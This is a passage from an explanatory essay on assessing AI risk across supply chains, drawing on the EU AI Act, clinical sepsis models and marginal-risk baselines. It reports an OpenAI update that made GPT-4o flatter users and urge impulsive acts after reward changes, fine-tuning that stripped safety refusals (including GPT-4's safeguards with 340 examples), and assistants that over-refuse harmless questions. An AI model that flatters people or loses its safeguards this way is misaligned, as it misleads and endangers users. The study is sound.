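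Most of this is not yet in force. The Omnibus, which the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as lifts and toys. The date for the assistant would depend on which category it fell under.

### Four cases that strain the roles

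Suppose C fine-tunes A's model on its own consultation notes. C becomes the assistant's provider if this is a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. C would probably not become the model's provider, because under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, that generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. As the system's provider, C would have a provider's duties for the system, while A's duties and test results would concern the model as it was before C fine-tuned it.

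In another case, a clinic manager asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants for a nursing job. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the clinic may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become its provider without modifying the software. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would place more responsibility on the chatbot's maker. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The clinic's legal position could therefore depend on what the maker wrote in these documents, even if the manager has never read them.

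If A publishes its model for download and a stranger removes the safeguards, A has contributed to what follows but cannot recall the stranger's copy. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes how food manufacturers record the batch numbers of their ingredients, so that a supplier who discovers contamination can warn everyone who received the same batch. A has no comparable list of the people who downloaded its model. Anyone who builds a high-risk system from the model becomes that system's provider, but A can do most of its preventive work only before the release.

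The roles fit least well when one company's AI agent calls another's. Suppose B lets the assistant arrange transport to hospital through a taxi company's agent, which calls a traffic agent that B has never heard of. Gardhouse and colleagues note that firms supplying tools to agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which then relies mainly on contracts. Reid and colleagues sort such arrangements by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all of them, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. B could switch off every agent if it governed them all, but only its own on the open internet. If the taxi agent and the traffic agent each waited for the other to confirm a route, the patient could arrive late even though both agents worked as designed.

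### The argument against a single assessment

These cases suggest a general argument about assessment:

1. The risk depends on choices that several parties make.
2. No party can see all of those choices.
3. Separate assessments of the parts do not add up to an assessment of the whole.
4. Each party can change its part after the assessment.

Therefore, no single party's one-time assessment settles how risky the system is.

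The conclusion rules out both a one-time assessment and assessment by a single party, for different reasons. A one-time assessment fails because parties can change things later. If nobody ever changed anything, A, B and C could settle the matter with one thorough joint study. The other premises rule out assessment by a single party. A company that saw and controlled everything could assess the system alone, though it would have to repeat the work whenever it made a change. An objection can therefore defeat one part of the conclusion without affecting the other.

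### Does the risk really depend on several parties?

Some companies do almost everything themselves. OpenAI trains models, builds ChatGPT from them and offers it directly to the public, so it has the test results and usage records and can fix problems itself. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Supply Chains* that teams within one organisation can fix problems without the barriers that separate companies.

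Integration reduces the number of parties, but users remain outside the company, and what they ask and how much they trust the answers still affect the risk. An integrated company also has many hands inside it, like Thompson's government. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses this internal problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider following the code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, one group supervises the work, a second manages the risks, a third helps and watches the managers, and a fourth checks that the arrangements are adequate. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code allocates prevention within A but does not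 cover B or C.

Most of the industry is less integrated than OpenAI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, from November 2026, started with 36 makers of large models and searched for public documents about their dealings since November 2022. The researchers used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Some links pass through intermediaries, such as ByteDance, which appears as a user of OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The researchers then measured how unevenly the established ties between companies were distributed.

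| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties belonging to the best-connected 10% | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of each company's squared share. Concentration lets assessors learn about many products by studying a few large suppliers, but it also means that a fault at one of those suppliers can affect many products at once.

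The figures need some caution because the search started from large model makers, which made it bound to find many ties around them, and because it counted relationships without measuring their commercial size. The researchers conclude that concentration is rising, and the share of the best-connected 10% has grown since late 2023. But the number in the last column has also tended to rise, which by itself would suggest a more even network. The individual records look fairly reliable. In a random sample of 50, the researchers confirmed 45 in full, found one error and could not check four because the sources were unavailable. They could not include private contracts, so even a project designed to map the supply chain covers only part of it.

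### Could somebody see everything?

The parties' view is limited partly by choice. A could show its test results to B, and all three companies could open their records to an auditor. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information the AI Act already requires. If secrecy were the only obstacle, the second premise would describe current business practice, and a law could make it false.

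Another obstacle is that information can become less accurate as companies combine it. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues studied this problem in explanations of automated decisions. In their example, one company's software reads job applications, another's extracts details, and an employer's tool produces a score. The employer must explain a low score to an applicant. Each company can describe how small changes to its input would alter its output, and the employer multiplies these descriptions together to explain the whole chain.

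Each description contains some error. For a line of d companies, the researchers proved a limit of the form

e₁ ≤ a^(d−1) · e_d + b(1 + a + … + a^(d−2))

where e_d is the expected squared error in the explanation from the first company in the line, e₁ is the error in the employer's final explanation, and a and b are constants that depend on the models and on the size of the errors that each company adds. If a = 2, b = 1 and the first company's error is 1, the limit is 3 for two companies and 15 for four. The growth is exponential when a is greater than 1. This is an upper limit, and many chains would do better, but the researchers also showed that it is tight, so no lower limit of this kind would hold for every chain.

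They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, using 50 trials of 100 cases each. They compared the combined explanation with one from someone who could query the whole chain. The two agreed less as the chain gained more levels and as each company had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more in the application to reverse the decision.

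The study's networks were far simpler than a modern language model. The employer could also avoid much of the problem by querying its suppliers' models directly, though each explanation might take hundreds or thousands of queries. The study therefore supports a limited version of the premise. Even companies that share information honestly may give each other a distorted picture, and a better one requires access to the models as well as reports about them.

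### Can assessors add up the parts?

Safety engineers often assess components separately. A pump maker can buy a valve with a known failure rate, pair it with an independent alarm and calculate how often both will fail. This modular approach has made many complicated products safe, and it is the best objection to the claim that separate AI assessments do not amount to an assessment of the whole system.

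The calculation works if the engineers know how the failures are related. For the clinic's assistant, the formula is

P(wrong advice reaches patient) = P(model is wrong) × P(filter misses the error, given that the model is wrong).

With the earlier figures, A's model gives wrong advice to 5% of patients and B's filter misses 25% of those mistakes, so wrong advice would reach 1.25% of patients, or 5 in 400. But B may have tested the filter on answers about typical chest pain, while the model mostly makes mistakes about unusual symptoms. If the filter misses 75% of the model's mistakes, wrong advice will reach 3.75% of patients, or 15 in 400. A's and B's figures would both be correct for the cases they tested, but the combined estimate would be too low by a factor of three.

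Engineers call this problem dependent failure and routinely look for it. B could look for it by testing its filter on the mistakes A's model actually makes. The objection therefore succeeds where the parties can test the connection between their components, but it is weaker where one component becomes part of another. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when connected, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Once B has fine-tuned A's model, different combinations of original model and later training could have produced the same behaviour, so an investigator may be unable to trace a fault to either company. Sheh and Geappen similarly warn that risks from different AI suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce.

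Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also tested how a developer's choices limit the companies that build on its model. They used photographs of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a sensitive characteristic such as sex, which should not affect the answer. The researchers trained base models to minimise

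prediction error + α × unfairness

where a larger α puts more weight on fairness. They varied α from 0 to 25.6, used several definitions of fairness, and then fine-tuned each base model with fairness settings of its own. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

The stronger the fairness requirement on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. Choices made during fine-tuning affected this trade-off much less. A company could therefore inherit a restriction that it would not discover by examining only its own work. Leaving fairness out of the base model also has consequences later, so the result is not a reason for developers to ignore it. The experiment's design also increased the base model's influence, because the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer of each network. A company that retrained more of the model might escape more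 of the restriction.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to illustrate the same point. After the levees broke, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees would not repair, had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Stronger levees still help, but the essay argues that reducing the hazard in each component, one organisation at a time, may reduce harm by less than the separate reports suggest.

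### Could the parties stop changing things?

Contracts can prevent many changes. C could require a fixed version of the assistant, and B could require a fixed version of A's model and months of notice before A withdraws it. If everyone kept to these terms, a single assessment would stay valid for longer.

But C cannot fix by contract how much its patients trust the assistant, and B can keep an old model only as long as A agrees to run it. When A replaces the model, B may be unable to restore the old behaviour by adjusting its own part. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues call this dispersed control. A freeze would also delay repairs. If A discovered that its model overlooked heart attacks in women, C would want the new version quickly, along with a new assessment.

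### Laws that make one party responsible

A law can name one responsible party so that an injured patient does not have to investigate a supply chain. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for software, under which a producer pays for the damage its product causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. The EU has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows an injured person to claim against several companies for the same damage.

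Such laws determine who must pay. They can also encourage prevention, because a clinic network that expects to pay for A's mistakes has reason to demand A's test results before signing a contract. But C can be liable without knowing how often the model fails. NIST adds that outside suppliers may not have the same risk tolerance as the organisation that uses their technology, so C could end up paying for a risk that A considered acceptable.

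Responsibility can also fall on a party that lacks practical control. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software companies passed the job of managing risk to users in this position. Reed and colleagues object to placing every duty on one party because that party would answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, here C. A and B would share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The patient would then know where to complain first, and A and B would still have to do the work that only they can do.

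### Who is vulnerable and who is expected to act

Experts mostly expect large developers and public authorities to do this preventive work. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the panel rated how vulnerable each kind of actor was to 24 risks and how responsible it was for addressing them.

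The panel judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some experts put nearly all the emphasis on developers, who make the main design decisions. Others thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

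In other industries, it is normal for one group to be at risk and another to be in charge of managing that risk. Passengers are vulnerable to aircraft failures, for example, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, points out that other industries address this split with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

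The survey measures experts' opinions of responsibility, which they had to judge by considering an actor's obligation to lead, its capability and its causal influence. Obligation is close to preventive responsibility, but the definition does not include blame or liability. The paper attributes causal influence to actors whose failure to act allows a harm to occur, while MIT's website defines it as the extent to which an actor causes or contributes to the harm. A regulator that overlooked a dangerous product would score highly on the paper's definition and perhaps much lower on the website's. The ranking is therefore good evidence about whom experts expect to act, but a court could not use it to apportion damages for an injury.

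### Should deployers assess only their own uses?

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a narrower task for deployers, who would assess and reduce the risks of their particular uses of AI but would not have to assess systemic risks. Policymakers would first map the people, organisations and technology involved in a given harm, and then decide where to intervene. Companies would bring in outsiders with relevant expertise, because neither developers nor deployers have all the knowledge they need.

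This would suit C, which knows its patients, opening hours and nurses' routines, and so can judge whether the assistant is suitable for night-time calls about chest pain. C cannot estimate whether A's model could help someone build a weapon. The EU's code of practice already gives that kind of work to the makers of the most capable models, who must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

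The division leaves a gap between the two tasks. The Act's duties on systemic risk would not cover the older, modest model that 40 clinic networks relied on in the earlier example. Each network could assess its own use properly and find the risk acceptable without noticing that one faulty update could disrupt them all. A regulator or an association of clinics would have to find out how many networks depended on the model and whether they had a substitute, because none of the 40 assessments would contain that information.

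## What makes risk change after deployment

An AI system's estimated risk can rise because the system has become more dangerous, or because somebody has found better evidence of a danger that was already there. If the clinics' assistant appears to miss more heart attacks this month, C needs to know which happened before blaming A's latest update.

### Changes in the risk and changes in the estimate

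A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how an estimate can change on its own. The software company Epic Systems released the program in 2018 and reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations.

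IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan article about a study by the university's own researchers, attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Their study lowered the estimate of the model's accuracy without any change to the model itself.

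Later research supports the lower figure on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. AUCs in individual outside tests have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

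Hospitals made a real change when they replaced the program with a second version, which Epic released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. Across the health systems, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. When the researchers set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by version 1 had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2. The study measured accuracy rather than injuries, but staff who switched had more accurate warnings. For the more than 100 organisations still using version 1 in August 2025, only the estimate of the risk had changed.

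Sometimes a risk and the way it is measured change at the same time. An early study of ChatGPT found disclaimers in 10.8% to 13.1% of its answers about hepatitis B. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* later found a disclaimer or a referral to a professional in 99% of models' medical answers. Newer models may well be more cautious, but the later study also used a broader definition and different questions. Finding out how much of the increase was real would require applying one definition to old and new models' answers to the same questions.

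*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes a similar distinction for the most advanced models, between risks missed in the assessment before release and risks that arise because somebody improves a model already in use. A developer can reduce the first kind with better tests, but the second requires testing again after the improvement.

### Five sources of real change

| Source of change | Example for the clinics' assistant | Who controls it |
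|---|---|---|
| The model is updated | A's new model agrees too readily with patients who play down their symptoms | A |
| The system gains tools, instructions or fine-tuning | B fine-tunes the model on medical records | Mostly B |
| People use it more, differently or with more trust | Nurses stop checking the answers | C in part, and the users |
| Attackers or surroundings change | A new virus causes symptoms that resemble a heart attack | C in part; often nobody |
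| Safeguards weaken or improve | B's filter cannot read a photograph that a patient sends | Whoever runs the safeguard |

An event can fit more than one row. For example, B's fine-tuning may weaken the refusals that A built into the model. Recording such an event under the decision that started it helps the parties avoid counting one change twice. In this case, they would record it under B's decision to fine-tune and list the weaker refusals as an effect.

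### Model updates

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

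The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing rewards for good answers, and had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

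Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the other results. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

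OpenAI did not publish the rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update, or say how many people came to harm, so nobody can calculate the increase in risk from this case. It is still good evidence that an update can make a model's behaviour more dangerous without failing the developer's tests. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had contained too little information. If A did the same, B and C would probably first hear of the change from patients.

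### Fine-tuning, instructions and tools

Developers adapt existing models on a large scale. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 published variants of four small models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

Adapting a model can undo part of its safety training. Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that a few deliberately harmful examples were enough to compromise this training, and that ordinary, harmless data could also weaken it, though less.

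In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how consistently fine-tuning makes models less safe. They fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers, repeated each run five times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in training), and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. Every model trained on human-written answers complied with substantially more of the requests than the original had. The size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After the same training, one model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. When the researchers trained a model on its own answers instead, its safety declined much less, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the decline.

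More recent work shows that the effect also depends on the model and the subject. *SafeTune* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 combinations of models and harmless training data. The researchers measured how often each model refused harmful requests in seven sets of tests and averaged the results. The table gives the change in this average after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
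|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less often afterwards. Training on code barely affected one model's refusals but almost eliminated another's, so B could not predict the effect on its assistant from the subject of its training data.

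Other studies of medical models found mostly similar results. *JMedEthicBench* compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models were less safe than the models they came from, but a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. Medical fine-tuning therefore does not have to weaken safety, but a developer has to design for that and check the result.

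Some of the measured decline in safety may come from the tests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five sets of data and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training, but by the end only the smallest model was more harmful on average, and one had become safer. Models that had learned to answer exam questions with a single letter often answered dangerous questions the same way, and an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. In such cases the estimated risk rose because the model had lost the ability to answer.

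Measured refusal rates also depend on the choice of questions. In the *SafeTune* experiment, the same medically trained model refused 79.5% of harmful requests in one set of tests and 22.1% in another. Fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but these experiments used small models and do not provide a figure that B could apply to A's model. They also mainly test harmful requests. B's fine-tuning could make the assistant better at recognising heart attacks and also more willing to give advice about poisons.

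New instructions can change a system without any training, as Neumann and colleagues showed in their experiment on the placement of demographic information. Tools can too, and people outside the supply chain may build them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that lets customers send more requests per hour but leaves the model unchanged. The higher limit makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Other companies sell such agents to the public, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country.

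### Changes in use and trust

Users can change the risk even if the software stays the same. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. That made flattery more dangerous, since a model that agrees with everything can do more harm to somebody in a crisis than to somebody who wants a recipe. OpenAI gave no figures, so the size of this shift is unknown.

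Deployers can change the risk by using a system at a different point in their work. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed five people who develop, attack or regulate products that contain AI. One of them, the research director of a medical device company, described software that screens images for disease. A single service controlled the whole process in Scotland, but in England several people examined the images in turn, and the software was used at two different points in that sequence. Its position affected the proportions of sick and healthy people whom the process classified correctly. He gave no numbers, but the effect is plausible because the images that reach the software depend on who has already looked at them.

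Greater trust can also increase risk substantially. In the earlier example, nurses or patients caught three of the assistant's five dangerous errors. If they came to trust it so much that they caught only one, four patients would be injured instead of two, even though the model, the filter and the number of patients had not changed.

Records of how staff respond to a system's advice can provide some evidence of how much they trust it. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. For two of them, the records showed how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. Changes in this behaviour had no clear association with the accuracy of the models' probabilities. But if staff follow wrong advice more often, risk increases even if the advice is no less accurate. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

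### Attackers, surroundings and data drift

A system can become more dangerous without changing if attackers learn new ways to attack it. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 examples. Publishing such a result increases the risk because more people then know how to attack the model. The developer's estimate of the risk should also rise, because the developer has learned of an existing weakness.

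Attackers may not need access to the software. A security expert told Crabtree and colleagues that he could trigger a modern car's emergency brakes by shining bright lights at its sensors. This was his professional opinion, not the result of a measured test. Developers can block known attacks, but nobody in the supply chain controls which new ones attackers discover.

Most research on changing surroundings concerns data drift, a change in the data a deployed system receives compared with the data its developer used. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* uses the term for a mismatch that makes a model perform worse, and distinguishes drift over time from drift between settings. A difference between settings may exist on the first day of use, and is a change after deployment only if somebody moves the system, for instance to a clinic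 in another country.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If X is what the system receives and Y is the patient's actual condition, then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X).

Dataset drift changes P(X), and concept drift changes P(Y | X). If more patients over 80 start using the assistant, P(X) changes. If a new virus causes chest tightness, P(Y | X) changes as well, because that symptom is now less likely to mean a heart attack.

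Data drift comes from the fourth source of change, the surroundings, although people usually notice it as a fault in the model. Practitioners interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reported problems of this kind, and the study lists new treatment guidelines and different laboratory equipment among the causes. C controls some causes of drift, but no party controls others, such as an epidemic.

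Researchers had already documented such changes in hospitals before 2025. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had among the earlier patients.

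The COVID-19 pandemic caused a faster change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from version 1 of Epic's model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of daily alerts grew by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained, which relieved the staff but also removed a possible warning for patients who did have sepsis. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

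A larger study shows how easily people can misread drift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied one fixed algorithm to the records of 7.2 million US veterans. The algorithm predicts who will die or go into hospital within 90 days, and the researchers examined the 10% of veterans with the highest scores. Between the first and last years of the study, the proportion of this group who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false alarms. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic.

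The algorithm had not become noticeably worse at finding the veterans in danger, however. It flagged about 48% of them in both years. Deaths and hospital stays had become rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of all veterans in the study, while the algorithm still flagged a tenth of the population. The proportion of correct flags is

(share of cases found × share of people who are cases) ÷ share of people flagged,

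which gives 0.48 × 3.8% ÷ 10%, or about 18%, in the first year and 0.48 × 3.0% ÷ 10%, or about 14%, in the last. The change in how common the outcomes were therefore explains nearly all of the decline. The list of high-risk veterans did become less useful for allocating care, but a retrained algorithm that found the same share of cases would have had the same problem.

Drift can also arise from a hospital's own routines. Kopanitsa studied four systems whose models, alert thresholds and purposes stayed the same, but all four became less accurate, with AUCs falling by 0.02 to 0.07. Their calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities matched actual rates, declined earlier and more consistently. Their calibration slopes were close to 1, the value for a perfectly calibrated model, before deployment and later fell to between 0.69 and 0.89. A slope below 1 usually means that a model's high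 predictions are too high and its low predictions too low.

This decline was more strongly associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' age or other demographics. If nurses enter blood pressure an hour later than they used to, a model may have to make its prediction without that reading. The study covered only one organisation and could not prove what caused the decline, but it gives C a reason to check its own record-keeping before asking A to repair the model.

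### Changes in safeguards

A safeguard may work for one kind of input and fail for another. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* examined 300 answers that AI models gave to questions about back pain. A health disclaimer appeared in 82.8% of the answers to text questions but in only 28% of the answers to questions with medical images. Three leading models almost always included a disclaimer with text but never with images. The study had only 50 image answers and compared two tasks rather than measuring change over time. Still, it suggests that if B let patients upload photographs, the assistant's existing warnings might appear less often than B assumed.

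Parties can also repair safeguards. In the *SafeTune* experiment, the smaller Llama model refused 78.1% of harmful requests on average before training on code and 13.6% afterwards. A quick edit to the model's parameters raised the rate to 68.0%, and a slower method with more training raised it to 99.1%. But the refusal rate for harmful requests does not show whether a model has also begun to refuse harmless ones. That would matter to B, because an assistant that refused every question about overdoses could leave a parent without help after a child swallowed tablets.

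Because A, B and C each run safeguards of their own, any of them can repair or weaken one that the others rely on.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

After enough changes, the old assessment may describe a system that nobody uses any more. The parties could try to decide when this has happened by looking at the system's version number, purpose, behaviour or risk. The table applies these tests to three cases.

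| Test | GPT-4o update | Kopanitsa's four clinical systems | A chatbot that people begin to use for personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Same name | Same | Same |
| Purpose | Same | Same | Same on paper, different in practice |
| Behaviour on fixed questions | Different, if the questions can reveal flattery | Same | Same |
| Risk | Probably higher | Probably higher | Different, but perhaps in either direction |

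Version numbers are easy to check, but the supplier decides when to change them. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year under the same name. A single version can also cover several models. Each health system in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had tuned version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at a score of 37. An assessment of version 2 at one health system would therefore have been a poor guide to the other.

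Purpose is a better test in some respects because it affects who could come to harm and how. It is also familiar to regulators, and under Article 25 of the AI Act a new purpose can make a company responsible for a high-risk system. The device company that Crabtree and colleagues interviewed asks whether each modification changes the device's intended use. Replacing a component because a supplier has gone bankrupt usually doesn't change it. If a modification changes the basic reason for using the device and the regulator then asks for a clinical trial, approval can take up to a year and a half. But this test would not have flagged the GPT-4o update or the decline in Kopanitsa's systems, since neither involved a new purpose.

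Testing behaviour can detect changes that a supplier has not announced. B could put the same 1,000 questions to the assistant every week and compare the answers, but it would need to decide how large a difference matters. This is difficult because chance can produce large differences. Fraser and colleagues found that two models with identical training differed by nine percentage points because of the random seed alone. With a threshold of five points, B might treat such models as different systems, but with a threshold of 15 it could overlook a serious decline. Fixed questions would also have revealed nothing about Kopanitsa's systems, because the hospital had begun to send the models different inputs, while each model would still have given the same output for the same input.

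A test based on risk comes closest to what patients care about, but C would have to assess the system to find out whether it needed a new assessment. Total risk can also change without making the old assessment wrong. If more patients of the same kind use the assistant, C can calculate the effect from the existing figures. And the total can stay the same while its causes change, for example if a new model misses fewer heart attacks but gives more dangerous advice about drugs.

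Small changes create a further difficulty for all four tests. Crabtree and colleagues point out that updates a regulator approved in advance could add up to a substantial modification. Suppose B accepts any update that lowers the assistant's refusal rate by no more than two percentage points. Ten such updates could lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule. B can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed, rather than with the previous version.

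The parties need to know whether the assumptions behind the assessment are still true, and different tests are useful for different assumptions. They do not have to settle whether the assistant is still "the same system". If B lets patients upload photographs, the assumption that they send only text is no longer true, so B must repeat its tests of the filter and the warnings with images. C's assessment of the telephone desks remains valid as long as the nurses there cannot receive photographs.

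## Compared with what: baselines and marginal risk

Suppose B tests an updated assistant and estimates that it will contribute to 105 injuries a year. C cannot decide from that figure alone whether to accept the update. The same patients might have suffered 100 injuries with the old version, or 120 if the clinics had never introduced an assistant.

The situation with which an assessor compares a risk is the baseline. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given AI system and the risk at the baseline:

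marginal risk = risk with the system − risk at the baseline.

The update has a marginal risk of +5 injuries compared with the old version and −15 compared with a service without AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total amount. The update's absolute risk is 105 injuries.

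### Four baselines and the questions they answer

- *The world before modern AI* shows what AI has added to the risk altogether. C would compare the assistant with telephone nurses working alone.
- *The world with the AI already available* shows what one more release would change. If B held back the update, patients would still have the old version and could also ask a general-purpose chatbot.
- *A competitor's product* shows which of two products is riskier. C would want to know this when choosing a supplier.
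- *The same system at an earlier date* shows whether its risk has risen or fallen. C would compare this year's injuries with those in the assistant's first year, for the same number and kind of patients.

A baseline without modern AI can be an actual past year or an imagined present in which nobody has AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then asks experts how much AI adds to it.

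Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a baseline. It can represent the world before AI if people used to do the work, but comparing test scores may reveal little about risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), leading models score about 52% on a virology test where experts score about 22%. Yet trials covering the whole path to a biological attack have measured only a low "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker.

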